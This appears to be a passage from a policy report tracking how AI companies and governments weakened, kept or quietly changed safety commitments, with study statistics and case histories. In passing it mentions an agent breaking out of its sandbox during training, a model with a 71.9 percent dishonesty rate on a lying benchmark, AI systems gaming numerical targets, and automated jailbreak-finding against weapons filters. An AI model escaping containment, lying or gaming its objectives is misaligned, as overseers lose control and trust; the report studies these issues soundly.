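| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% (58–87) | 41% (26–58) |
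| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% (31–66) | 11% (4–28) |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% (56–76) | 42% (32–53) |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% (65–95) | 62% (41–79) |
| Naver 2024 to 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% (51–85) | 25% (12–45) |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

(The strengthened column adds up to 77, not 76, because the study's figures for DeepMind's version 3.0 are off by one.)

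Companies weakened, removed or moved three in four of the existing commitments they changed. But if additions count as changes too, slightly more than half of all the changes strengthened a commitment or added one. About 230 existing commitments had no material change, roughly as many as companies weakened, removed or moved. Whether a framework as a whole got weaker depends on what the new commitments are worth, which a count can't show. Meta alone made a third of the additions, many of them about disclosure.

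The finding that most changes are weakenings is fairly robust. It holds in nine of the twelve revisions, all except DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's 2026 framework and xAI's December 2025 edition. Anthropic accounts for 103 of the 230 weakenings, but leaving it out lowers the share only to 67 percent. The finding also doesn't depend on counting mixed changes as weakenings. Without the 54 changes Zhu flagged as mixed, the share is 70 percent, and if they all counted as strengthenings, it would still be about 58 percent.

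### Silence

The eight revisions that came with an account of what had changed contain 392 material changes. Companies gave no hint of 118 of them, or 30 percent (26 to 35), and these are the silent changes on the lenient reading. The strict reading also counts changes that companies hinted at too vaguely to show what had happened, which brings the total to 252, or 64 percent (59 to 69).

xAI isn't in these rates, since it published no account to compare with the text. Leaving it out rather flatters the industry. Counting xAI's 88 changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43.

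Companies were slightly more open than average about changes to failure conditions. The two closest of the study's nine categories cover what triggers a test or counts as crossing a threshold, and what the company must do about the result. Of the 117 changes with an account in these two categories, about 56 percent failed the strict test and 23 percent failed the lenient one. Companies were least open about governance, such as who decides and who reviews, where 78 percent of changes failed the strict test. Zhu ran no statistical test on these differences, which may be partly due to chance.

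Companies were also less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70 percent) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 percent) and 62 percent of additions. By a standard test, the probability of so large a gap between weakenings and strengthenings arising by chance is about 2 percent.

On the lenient reading, the gap nearly disappears, at 33 percent against 30. Companies were about equally likely to leave out a weakening and a strengthening altogether. Among the changes they did mention, they usually said when they had strengthened a commitment, but when they had weakened one, they more often named the subject without saying which way it had moved. For example, DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" thresholds from which it had removed numbers.

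The pattern holds within seven of the eight revisions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because several revisions strengthened few commitments. OpenAI strengthened only two, and Anthropic (in version 3.0), Microsoft and Naver four each. Anthropic's comparison is 43 of 56 weakenings against three of four strengthenings, or 77 percent against 75. Even if direction made no difference, seven or more of the eight revisions would lean the same way about 7 percent of the time. The 2 percent figure is too low because it treats the changes as independent, when the same people presumably wrote all of each changelog.

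DeepMind's version 3.1 is the clearest case. The company's list of changes fully identified eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings. The edition was better than the one before, but someone who read only the list would have overestimated the improvement.

Zhu also split the revisions at 1 January 2026, when California's law on frontier AI took effect. After that date, the strict rate rose from 60 to 67 percent and the lenient rate from 23 to 35 percent, while the share of weakenings fell from 78 to 72 percent. These changes reveal little about the law's effect, because the mix of companies also changed. Only Anthropic and DeepMind have revisions with an account both before and after that date. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, while DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent.

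### How well the figures hold up

Zhu was the study's only human coder. A system built on Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass through the documents. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest, changing one. After three more runs of the first pass, Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where at least one run gave a different result. Two other Claude models acted as second coders for a sample of 50 entries.

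Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The second coders agreed closely with the final codes on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00) and on what had happened to the commitment (0.92 for both). Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only 0.59 and 0.60. Researchers commonly ask for 0.8 and consider anything under about 0.67 unreliable. The counts of weakened and strengthened commitments are therefore more reliable than the silence rates.

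Agreement among models from one family is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent people, since the models may make the same mistakes. Anthropic makes the models and also wrote the frameworks behind 165 of the 392 changes with an account. The coding doesn't seem to favor the company, since many of its changes were coded as weakenings, but a second human coder would be more reassuring.

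The lenient rate fell from 53 percent in the study's first version, from September 2026, to 30 percent in the November version. Between the two, Zhu re-examined the entries and changed 84 of them from silent to partly announced. The strict rate, which treats those two codes alike, fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Most of the corrections made companies look more open, which went against the study's thesis, so coding biased toward that thesis is unlikely to explain the entries still coded as silent.

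Whether a change was announced can be a close call. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy included a promise to delete a model's weights if the company could not meet the security standard. The post announcing 3.0 doesn't mention deletion. Zhu first coded the removal as partly announced, because Anthropic had said in general terms that it was replacing its unilateral commitments. Zhu later decided that this statement was enough to code the removal as fully announced. That is generous to Anthropic, since someone who read only the post would be unlikely to guess that this promise was gone.

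The rates also depend on how finely one splits the text. Suppose a company changes four commitments in one section and mentions only one of them in its changelog. Three of the four changes are silent if one counts by commitment, but nothing is silent if one counts by section, because the company has announced a change to that section. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate dropped to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. A person relying on one particular promise should care about the higher, commitment-level rates, though someone who only wants to know which parts of a policy to reread could reasonably use the section-level ones.

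Seven revisions are missing from the tallies, six of them Anthropic's. For five of those six, Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every change marked, so Zhu set the silent rate at zero by definition. That is fair for the silent rate, although a redline doesn't show which edits matter. But the count of weakenings and strengthenings also omits all four of Anthropic's revisions since version 3.0, so it misses the stronger outside review in 3.2 and the harder-to-reach research threshold in 3.4.

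As a check, Zhu traced one redlined revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found that it weakened four commitments, added one and strengthened none. Without the redline, a reader of Anthropic's written accounts would have missed one of those five changes and learned only part of another. The other two missing revisions are DeepMind's first and Anthropic's version 2.1, which dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance.

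The totals also weight every entry equally, so Anthropic's promise to pause counts as much as Microsoft's promise to discuss its framework every six months. Zhu has no comparable figure for any other industry. If banks or airlines describe changes to their risk policies just as poorly, the 64 percent would be evidence about corporate changelogs in general, not about AI companies.

The study counts only commitments, so these figures would not change if a company deleted all the warnings in its framework or doubled their number.

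### Scores and grades

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the content of frameworks at one point in time, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each framework on each criterion using seven levels from 0 to 100 percent, and gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". They then used weighted averages to score four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process.

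Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have improved a good deal by copying their rivals. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Applying a fixed method like this to every edition would show a trend, but there is little data so far. Only xAI and DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues list the criteria on which each lost points but don't compare the old and new totals. Anthropic's score of 34 percent is for version 2.2, which predates the company's largest revision.

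Gains on some measures can also offset losses on others in the total, so a company that dropped its promise to pause but appointed a chief risk officer and set up an internal audit might well score higher than before. The scores also depend on whether a process exists, not on how good it is. A company can score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

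Readers also cannot build a trend by combining different raters' results. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which also assessed research and other practices beyond the frameworks, gave Meta 5 percent and DeepMind 20.

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally. All four companies loosened something, but their edits were quite different, and the description fits Anthropic best. DeepMind dropped a stated option rather than a promise, OpenAI added a clause about competitors but kept its duty to halt, and Meta's 2026 text still implies that development has to wait for safeguards.

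The index's grades are a poor guide to change. Seven reviewers considered evidence on 37 indicators and gave letter grades in six areas, choosing their own weights within each area. The institute then averaged the results. Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, though it gave up its unconditional pause in between. It also received the highest grade for its safety framework, a B−. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have earned a C+. The institute added two indicators and a reviewer between the two editions, which could easily account for a difference that small.

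Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalizes open-source efforts such as its own. These are good reasons to treat the grades with some caution, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check against the frameworks.

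### Rules that lapse without an edit

A company can also weaken a rule by leaving it in place but no longer applying it, which a comparison of editions would not reveal. The Watchtower, a dashboard run by the nonprofit The Midas Project, includes such cases because it records apparent violations as well as changes to the text. Zhu notes that it has followed sixteen companies' policies since 2024. Its records can't be used to calculate a rate, because The Midas Project looks for retreats and breaches and doesn't list promises that companies keep.

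Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several apparent breaches of company safety frameworks, including one by xAI. The company's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied at least half the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but according to Gallagher, the framework made no such exception. The limit was still in the December edition, so a comparison of the two texts would show no change and would not reveal the apparent breach.

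In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cyber abilities. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered the Preparedness Framework's safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test for. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. If they are right, OpenAI narrowed the commitment by reinterpreting it without changing the text, so comparing editions of the framework would not reveal the change.

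Google had a similar dispute that month over a duty to run new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first pointed to its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had run more. In April, DeepMind narrowed the duty in version 3.1 of its framework.

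## Company roadmaps, mission statements and leaders' essays

Companies also make promises about AI in charters, lists of principles, tax filings and their leaders' essays. Some of these texts are revisions that replace an earlier version, as with Google's AI Principles, the mission line in OpenAI's tax filings and Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Others are separate, later works by the same author. If an essay from 2026 lacks a promise from 2018, the author may have abandoned the promise or may have been writing about something else.

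### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter for the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI was concerned that the late stages of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

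This failure condition is almost the reverse of a competitor clause, because a careful rival gives OpenAI a reason to stop competing. But the promise left OpenAI a lot of discretion. OpenAI would presumably judge which projects were value-aligned, and it left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". It gave one example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but said only that a typical condition "might be" this.

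Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pointed to the clause again in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay from February 2023. He added that if the harms of deploying models began to outweigh the benefits, OpenAI "would significantly change our plans". The wording is firm, but Altman didn't say how far the balance would have to shift or what the new plans would be. OpenAI never issued a second edition of the essay, but *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, by a critic who had seen a draft, marks what Altman cut and added before publication.

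Three years later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability as the principles behind OpenAI's work. The list has no promise to step aside, but Altman didn't say that it replaced the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website two months later, in late June 2026, with the promise intact. Euronews (2026) went further than the texts when it compared the two and concluded that OpenAI "will no longer step aside".

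So the promise still stood in mid-2026, at least formally, but OpenAI gave it little prominence. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) told governments that the five principles guide its work and didn't mention the Charter. If OpenAI has given up the promise, it owes readers an explanation, because Altman wrote in April that the company would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change".

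The promise may also have little practical effect now. OpenAI greeted the release of GPT-6 Astra in September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", and if it believes it has already reached AGI, no competitor can get there first. It is also unclear whether anyone could enforce the promise. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued the company and lost in May 2026. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the case left open whether OpenAI is a nonprofit dedicated to humanity or a corporation dedicated to its shareholders.

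### From one company's promise to everyone's

In the April principles, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to make sure they have solved serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This implies a wait, but "expect" is on the second rung of the ladder of strength, and Altman didn't say who would decide whether a problem was serious or solved.

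In the same text, Altman took back an old warning. In 2019 OpenAI had hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it wasn't sure how they would affect society. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry" that led OpenAI to its strategy of releasing models gradually and learning from their use. Companies rarely name a caveat they have dropped and explain what they learned. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, so OpenAI was wrong about that model, but this is little evidence about whether it should hold back a far more capable one.

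OpenAI's leaders returned to the subject twice more in 2026. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that an international organization should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Their plan's first goal was to build an automated AI researcher, and they thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They argued that alignment research needs such systems too. But if automated research also speeds up capabilities, the plan could make a slowdown necessary.

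On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wrote OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

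The proposal is structured as an if-then commitment, but Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They explained why they wanted shared rules by pointing to September, when OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent had broken out of its sandbox during training. They wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

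In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's leaders had already suggested an agreement to cap the yearly growth of frontier capabilities, and said that the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". The main change between 2018 and 2026 is who would have to act. The 2018 Charter committed OpenAI to stop on its own if a careful rival was ahead. The 2026 texts cover a much wider danger, the loss of human control, but mainly describe rules that other developers and governments would have to accept first.

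### The word "safely"

American nonprofits describe their mission in a public tax filing every year, so OpenAI's filings contain successive editions of its mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares them. In the filing for 2023, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, OpenAI cut this to one sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the loss of "safely" to OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company.

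OpenAI's deletion of "safely" from the mission statement in its filing is weaker evidence of retreat than it was made out to be in headlines. The new sentence is almost the same as the mission in the 2018 Charter, which didn't contain "safely" either, although OpenAI promised in the next sentence to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". OpenAI may simply have matched the filing to the wording it had used in public for years. The deletion also didn't remove a stopping condition, because a mission statement doesn't specify a trigger or a consequence.

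The other deletion, of the phrase about financial return, got less attention but may matter more. The phrase described how OpenAI would resist commercial pressure, and nothing in the new sentence replaces it. It would have been awkward for a group raising money from investors, so a link to the restructuring is easier to believe for this deletion than for the first.

### Google's list of forbidden uses

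Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, set out seven objectives and a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Google revised the principles in February 2025 and dropped the list. This is a true revision, since the new principles replaced the old ones under the same name.

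| Google would not pursue (2018) | What remains in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm; where the risk was material, only projects whose benefits substantially outweighed it | The weighing of benefits against foreseeable risks, as a general aim |
| Weapons, or other technologies mainly intended to injure people | Nothing specific |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing specific |
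| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Oversight and due diligence to align with international law and human rights |

The failure conditions in Google's old list were unusually simple. Most commitments in safety frameworks depend on tests of what a model can do, but to apply Google's ban on weapons, someone only had to know what a customer wanted to build. The ban had gaps, because it covered a technology's "principal purpose or implementation", and Pichai said at the time that Google would keep working with the military in other areas. He also warned that the list might evolve.

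James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in a blog post on 4 February 2025. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that developers had learned more about its risks since 2018. They also pointed to global competition for leadership in AI, argued that democracies should lead, and said that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security". They didn't mention the 2018 list, so a reader could have guessed that Google wanted more freedom to do defense work but would not have learned that Google had dropped its promise about weapons. Google added a note to Pichai's 2018 post sending readers to the new version and left the old list in place below the note.

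The reasons explain some of the deletions better than others. If democracies need AI for their defense, a company that wants to help them has a coherent case against a ban on weapons. That argument doesn't explain why Google dropped its promise on surveillance, which ruled out only surveillance that broke accepted international norms. Another possible defense is that the old test had become hard to apply, because a general-purpose model has no principal purpose. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but Google could have addressed it by banning certain uses in its contracts.

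On the same day, Google DeepMind published the second edition of its Frontier Safety Framework. This edition has no rule about which customers or purposes Google should refuse, so it doesn't replace the lost list.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a non-binding Roadmap, a list of safety projects with deadlines, alongside its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wondered why the goals weren't in the policy itself and guessed that it was because they change a lot. The person who led the rewrite defended it in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which welcomed the Roadmap and said that some of the old requirements had been distorting Anthropic's safety work.

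Anthropic gives each goal a target date and, for many of them, says how confident it is of succeeding. When it completes a goal or changes one meaningfully, it moves the old wording to an archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), with the date it set that version, the target and an explanation of the outcome. The October edition of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) also has a log of twelve updates. The log even records the correction of a typo in the May edition, which listed a security project's deadline as 15 September instead of 30 September.

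| Goal set in February 2026 | Target | Change along the way | Outcome by 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all outside bounty hunters together | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave | 1 October 2026 | Later start for a publication deadline | Retired, partly met |
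| Study data retention and use the results to set new goals | 1 April 2026 | None | Study finished 29 March, no new goal |
| Choose one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | First phase of one chosen project moved from 15 May to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without the planned physical security |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None | Completed by 8 July, two new goals in October |

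#### One goal from start to finish

The first goal in the table shows the system working well. Anthropic runs a program that pays outsiders who find ways around the filters that stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons. In February it set a goal of building an internal method that would match or exceed the participants' collective abilities. It said a report would include a judgment of whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed because this was a research problem.

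In October Anthropic reported that it had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties the company ran between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered eight bounty questions and three generations of filters, making 24 pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

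This is a clear result on a test that Anthropic had described in advance, and it came almost three months early. It doesn't fully match the goal, which covered both chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic describes a comparison only on biological ones. Beating the best submission in each pair also isn't quite the same as beating all the participants together, who might have found a greater variety of weaknesses. Anthropic judged its own success and promised a fuller account later. The result may also be more reassuring about the testing than about the filters, since attackers could eventually build similar systems.

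#### A goal that Anthropic softened

As part of its goal on Claude's Constitution, Anthropic promised in February to update the public text within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed this to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the updated text, inside or outside the company. If Anthropic revised the Constitution on 1 January and deployed a model trained on it on 1 May, the deadline for publishing the new text would be 1 April under the February wording and 30 July under the July wording. If it never deployed such a model, the July wording wouldn't require it to publish the new text at all.

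Anthropic said it had "clarified the language", but the edit was a material change because it altered the trigger, and it weakened the goal. A sensible argument for the new rule is that the public would learn little about how Claude behaves from a draft that has shaped no model in use.

On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form". As planned, it had kept the Constitution public, included tests against it in its alignment assessments and used interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, in them. It had also tested its alignment arguments against deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It therefore fell short on the parts of the assessments that didn't involve interpretability, in which it had declared high confidence, compared with only moderate confidence in the parts that did.

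Anthropic had also promised a process to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards against the Constitution. It ran the process, found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching, and stopped running it routinely. A later check of another sample also found nothing. Stopping was reasonable if the process only duplicated other work. But it was designed to catch egregious problems that Claude could detect, so a clean result could mean that the data were fine or that the problems were too subtle for it. Even a worthwhile check for rare failures will also find nothing most of the time.

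In the Roadmap, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". Dropping the data check probably doesn't violate this, since the reason given was that the check was redundant. But it left the Roadmap without a dated goal under alignment, one of the four areas in which Anthropic says it must improve quickly. A separate goal on monitoring internal AI development covers part of the same ground. Anthropic says it is still thinking about which alignment goals would be most effective.

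The data retention goal ended in a similar way. Anthropic finished its study on time, then decided against a new goal because other internal processes would provide "adequate forcing functions". It had reserved the right to do so, but the Roadmap was itself supposed to be a forcing function. Anthropic gave a fuller explanation for the delayed security project. It had moved staff to broader security improvements that it thought would do more good, and it said it had become skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it added a goal on physical security for its data centers, an area the finished project had neglected.

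Anthropic has been less careful with the Roadmap's warnings than with its goals. In the October edition, the description of current capabilities is still dated February. The next danger it describes is still a model that helps expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, although Anthropic changed that threshold in its scaling policy in May. The section on automated research still lists measures for upholding the Constitution among the goals Anthropic expects to have mostly accomplished by the time AI can do such work. Anthropic thinks AI could do this work as soon as early 2027. The update log covers only the goals, so readers would not learn from it which warnings are out of date.

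One of the new goals breaks with the Roadmap's earlier approach. In February Anthropic wanted policies that would avoid slowing AI development in democracies relative to autocracies. In October it wrote that governments may need to target the pace of development directly, because "speed itself could become an important risk factor". By 15 January 2027 it will publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one.

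### Dario Amodei's essays

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same shift across separate essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) deliberately concentrates on the benefits of AI, such as compressing 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, though Amodei wrote in it that most people underestimate both the benefits and the risks. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is about the risks, including AI systems that turn against people, weapons of mass destruction, AI-assisted seizures of power and economic disruption. Comparing the essays' tone can mislead, because the later one has more warnings largely as a result of Amodei's choice of subject.

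In his 2024 essay, Amodei proposed no stopping condition and urged democracies to secure a lead in powerful AI. In his January 2026 essay, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and authoritarian states would continue. He wanted legislation to begin with transparency and become stricter if evidence of danger grew.

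By the autumn Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down, though he still rejected a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In the sequel, he wrote that developers need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", because everything is happening faster and AI is overtaking people in one field after another.

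That explains why Amodei now wants to go slower, but it only partly answers the objection he raised in January, that authoritarian states could carry on while others slow down. His answer is to combine export controls with talks. He also welcomes a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents, which is useful but falls far short of an agreement about pace.

The November essay outlines legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits on recursive self-improvement and control the overall pace of frontier AI. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These failure conditions are stronger in some ways than anything in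 Anthropic's own policy. They include a numerical waiting period, someone outside the company would enforce them, and a developer could not use a careless rival as an excuse because the rival would have to obey them too.

The proposed measures bind nobody until a legislature adopts them. Anthropic has committed on its own to the embedded evaluators and says it has taken first steps toward the rest. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it became convinced that AI can't be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince it.

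Amodei has long argued that a company can improve the whole industry by example, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that help a company recruit. It is less likely to work for a delay that makes the company lose its lead, which is a good reason to want a law.

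A voluntary agreement also carries legal risk. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had violated American antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI down. The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. A company might need a waiver to promise to slow down only if its rivals do, but not to promise to stop on its own.

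## National AI strategies of the United States, the United Kingdom and China

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now want governments to help decide when AI development should slow down. The American, British and Chinese governments have all published national strategies that warn about powerful AI, and a few of the warnings are as alarming as anything in a company's safety framework. But none of them says what would make the government halt or restrict development. The strategies mostly call for research, monitoring and tests.

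As with company leaders' essays, a warning's absence is better evidence of a change of mind when the later document revises the earlier one than when it replaces it. A new government or another agency may have written the replacement for a different purpose, without considering the old text.

An election doesn't show which of the two has happened. The American research plan had three editions under three presidents, and each later edition drew on the one before.

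### The American research plan, 2016 to 2023

The first edition was NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, published under President Obama in October 2016. NITRD coordinates federal computing research, and the plan guides the agencies that fund it. The first Trump administration revised the plan in *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), and the Biden administration revised it again in *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). In all three editions, the fourth strategy is about safety and security.

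| Subject | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety before use | "assurance is needed" before a system goes into widespread use | Same sentence | An open question about how much testing is enough |
| Long-term danger | Software that substantially rewrites itself | Same sentence | "Existential risk" from AGI, and two other dangers |
| Research called for | Four specific lines of work | The same four, plus methods for the "containment of AI" | "Additional research" |

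The 2016 plan warned that AI systems "may eventually" become capable of recursive self-improvement. In response, it called for research on building systems that check whether they still behave as their designers intended, confining systems while people evaluate them, teaching systems to infer what users value, and designing values that provably survive when a system modifies itself. Its footnotes cite a 2016 paper on AI accidents whose first author was Dario Amodei.

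The sentence about assurance comes closest to a failure condition, because it describes something that should be true before a system is widely used. But it doesn't specify who must provide the assurance, what would count as enough, or what happens without it. The agencies that follow the plan fund research, and the plan gives them no power to hold back a product.

In a companion report, quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a committee in the Obama White House concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that had urged the government to take those concerns seriously.) The committee argued that the right policies for the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government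 should work on current, milder security, privacy and safety problems, which would also build the capacity to deal with bigger ones later.

If the same policy is right in both cases, meeting a failure condition would not change it. This argument depends on having plenty of time, though, and the research plan supported that assumption by reporting that most AI researchers thought general AI was "still decades away". Holden Karnofsky, whose if-then commitments were described earlier, starts from the same uncertainty but proposes agreeing now on what to do if the fears turn out to be justified.

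In 2019 the Trump administration kept the long-term paragraph word for word. It added that methods for evaluating, deploying and containing AI must keep up with AI's capabilities, and admitted that technical solutions to several known safety problems "remain elusive". So the first change of government made the text slightly more cautious. The surviving paragraph is only weak evidence that the new administration agreed with it, because the 2019 editors mostly put new passages in front of the 2016 text and left the old text unchanged.

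The 2023 edition changed much more. The Biden administration wrote that long-term risks include "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". It also warned that AI could become so entangled in daily life that it causes large problems nobody can now predict, and that a system could learn to hit its numerical targets while avoiding the actual task. The new passage is more alarming, but it replaces the old one's four lines of research with a remark that these risks "need additional research".

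Other parts of the 2023 safety strategy make up for some of what was removed by calling for mathematical methods of proving that a system stays within set limits, and for ways to measure whether its goals match those of its designers. The long-term passage no longer calls for research on confining systems during evaluation, which became a practical problem with the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. The 2016 plan had included a useful topic, though nobody can say whether a sentence in a federal plan would have led to research that prevented the incident.

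The sentence about assurance became a question about what level of testing is sufficient for systems that people can't fully explain. The question sets a weaker standard but reflects the state of the science more accurately, because by 2023 nobody knew how to provide the assurance that the earlier editions had called for.

NITRD's summary of the 2023 update mentions neither the loss of the research agenda nor the addition of existential risk. Governments, like companies, can leave out changes that make them look more cautious. According to the summary, the update includes "relevant text" from the earlier editions, the 2019 strategies remained broadly valid, and a ninth strategy on international cooperation was new.

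### The Action Plan of 2025

In July 2025 the second Trump administration published *Winning the Race*, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). It has no passage on existential risk, AGI or self-improving software. This difference from the 2023 research plan may reflect the documents' different purposes rather than a deletion. The research plan sets out what funding agencies should study, while the Action Plan covers the whole government's AI policy, including power plants, chip factories, exports and the military.

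A fairer comparison would use the next edition of the research plan, which the administration promised in the Action Plan. That edition had not appeared a year later, when The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) reported in August that the White House science office had still not delivered an AI plan that was due.

The Action Plan promises in its introduction to monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". It later warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The 2023 passage on long-term risks didn't mention weapons. Compared with the 2023 document, the Action Plan drops the warning about AI escaping human control and makes the warning about people misusing AI more specific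 and more urgent.

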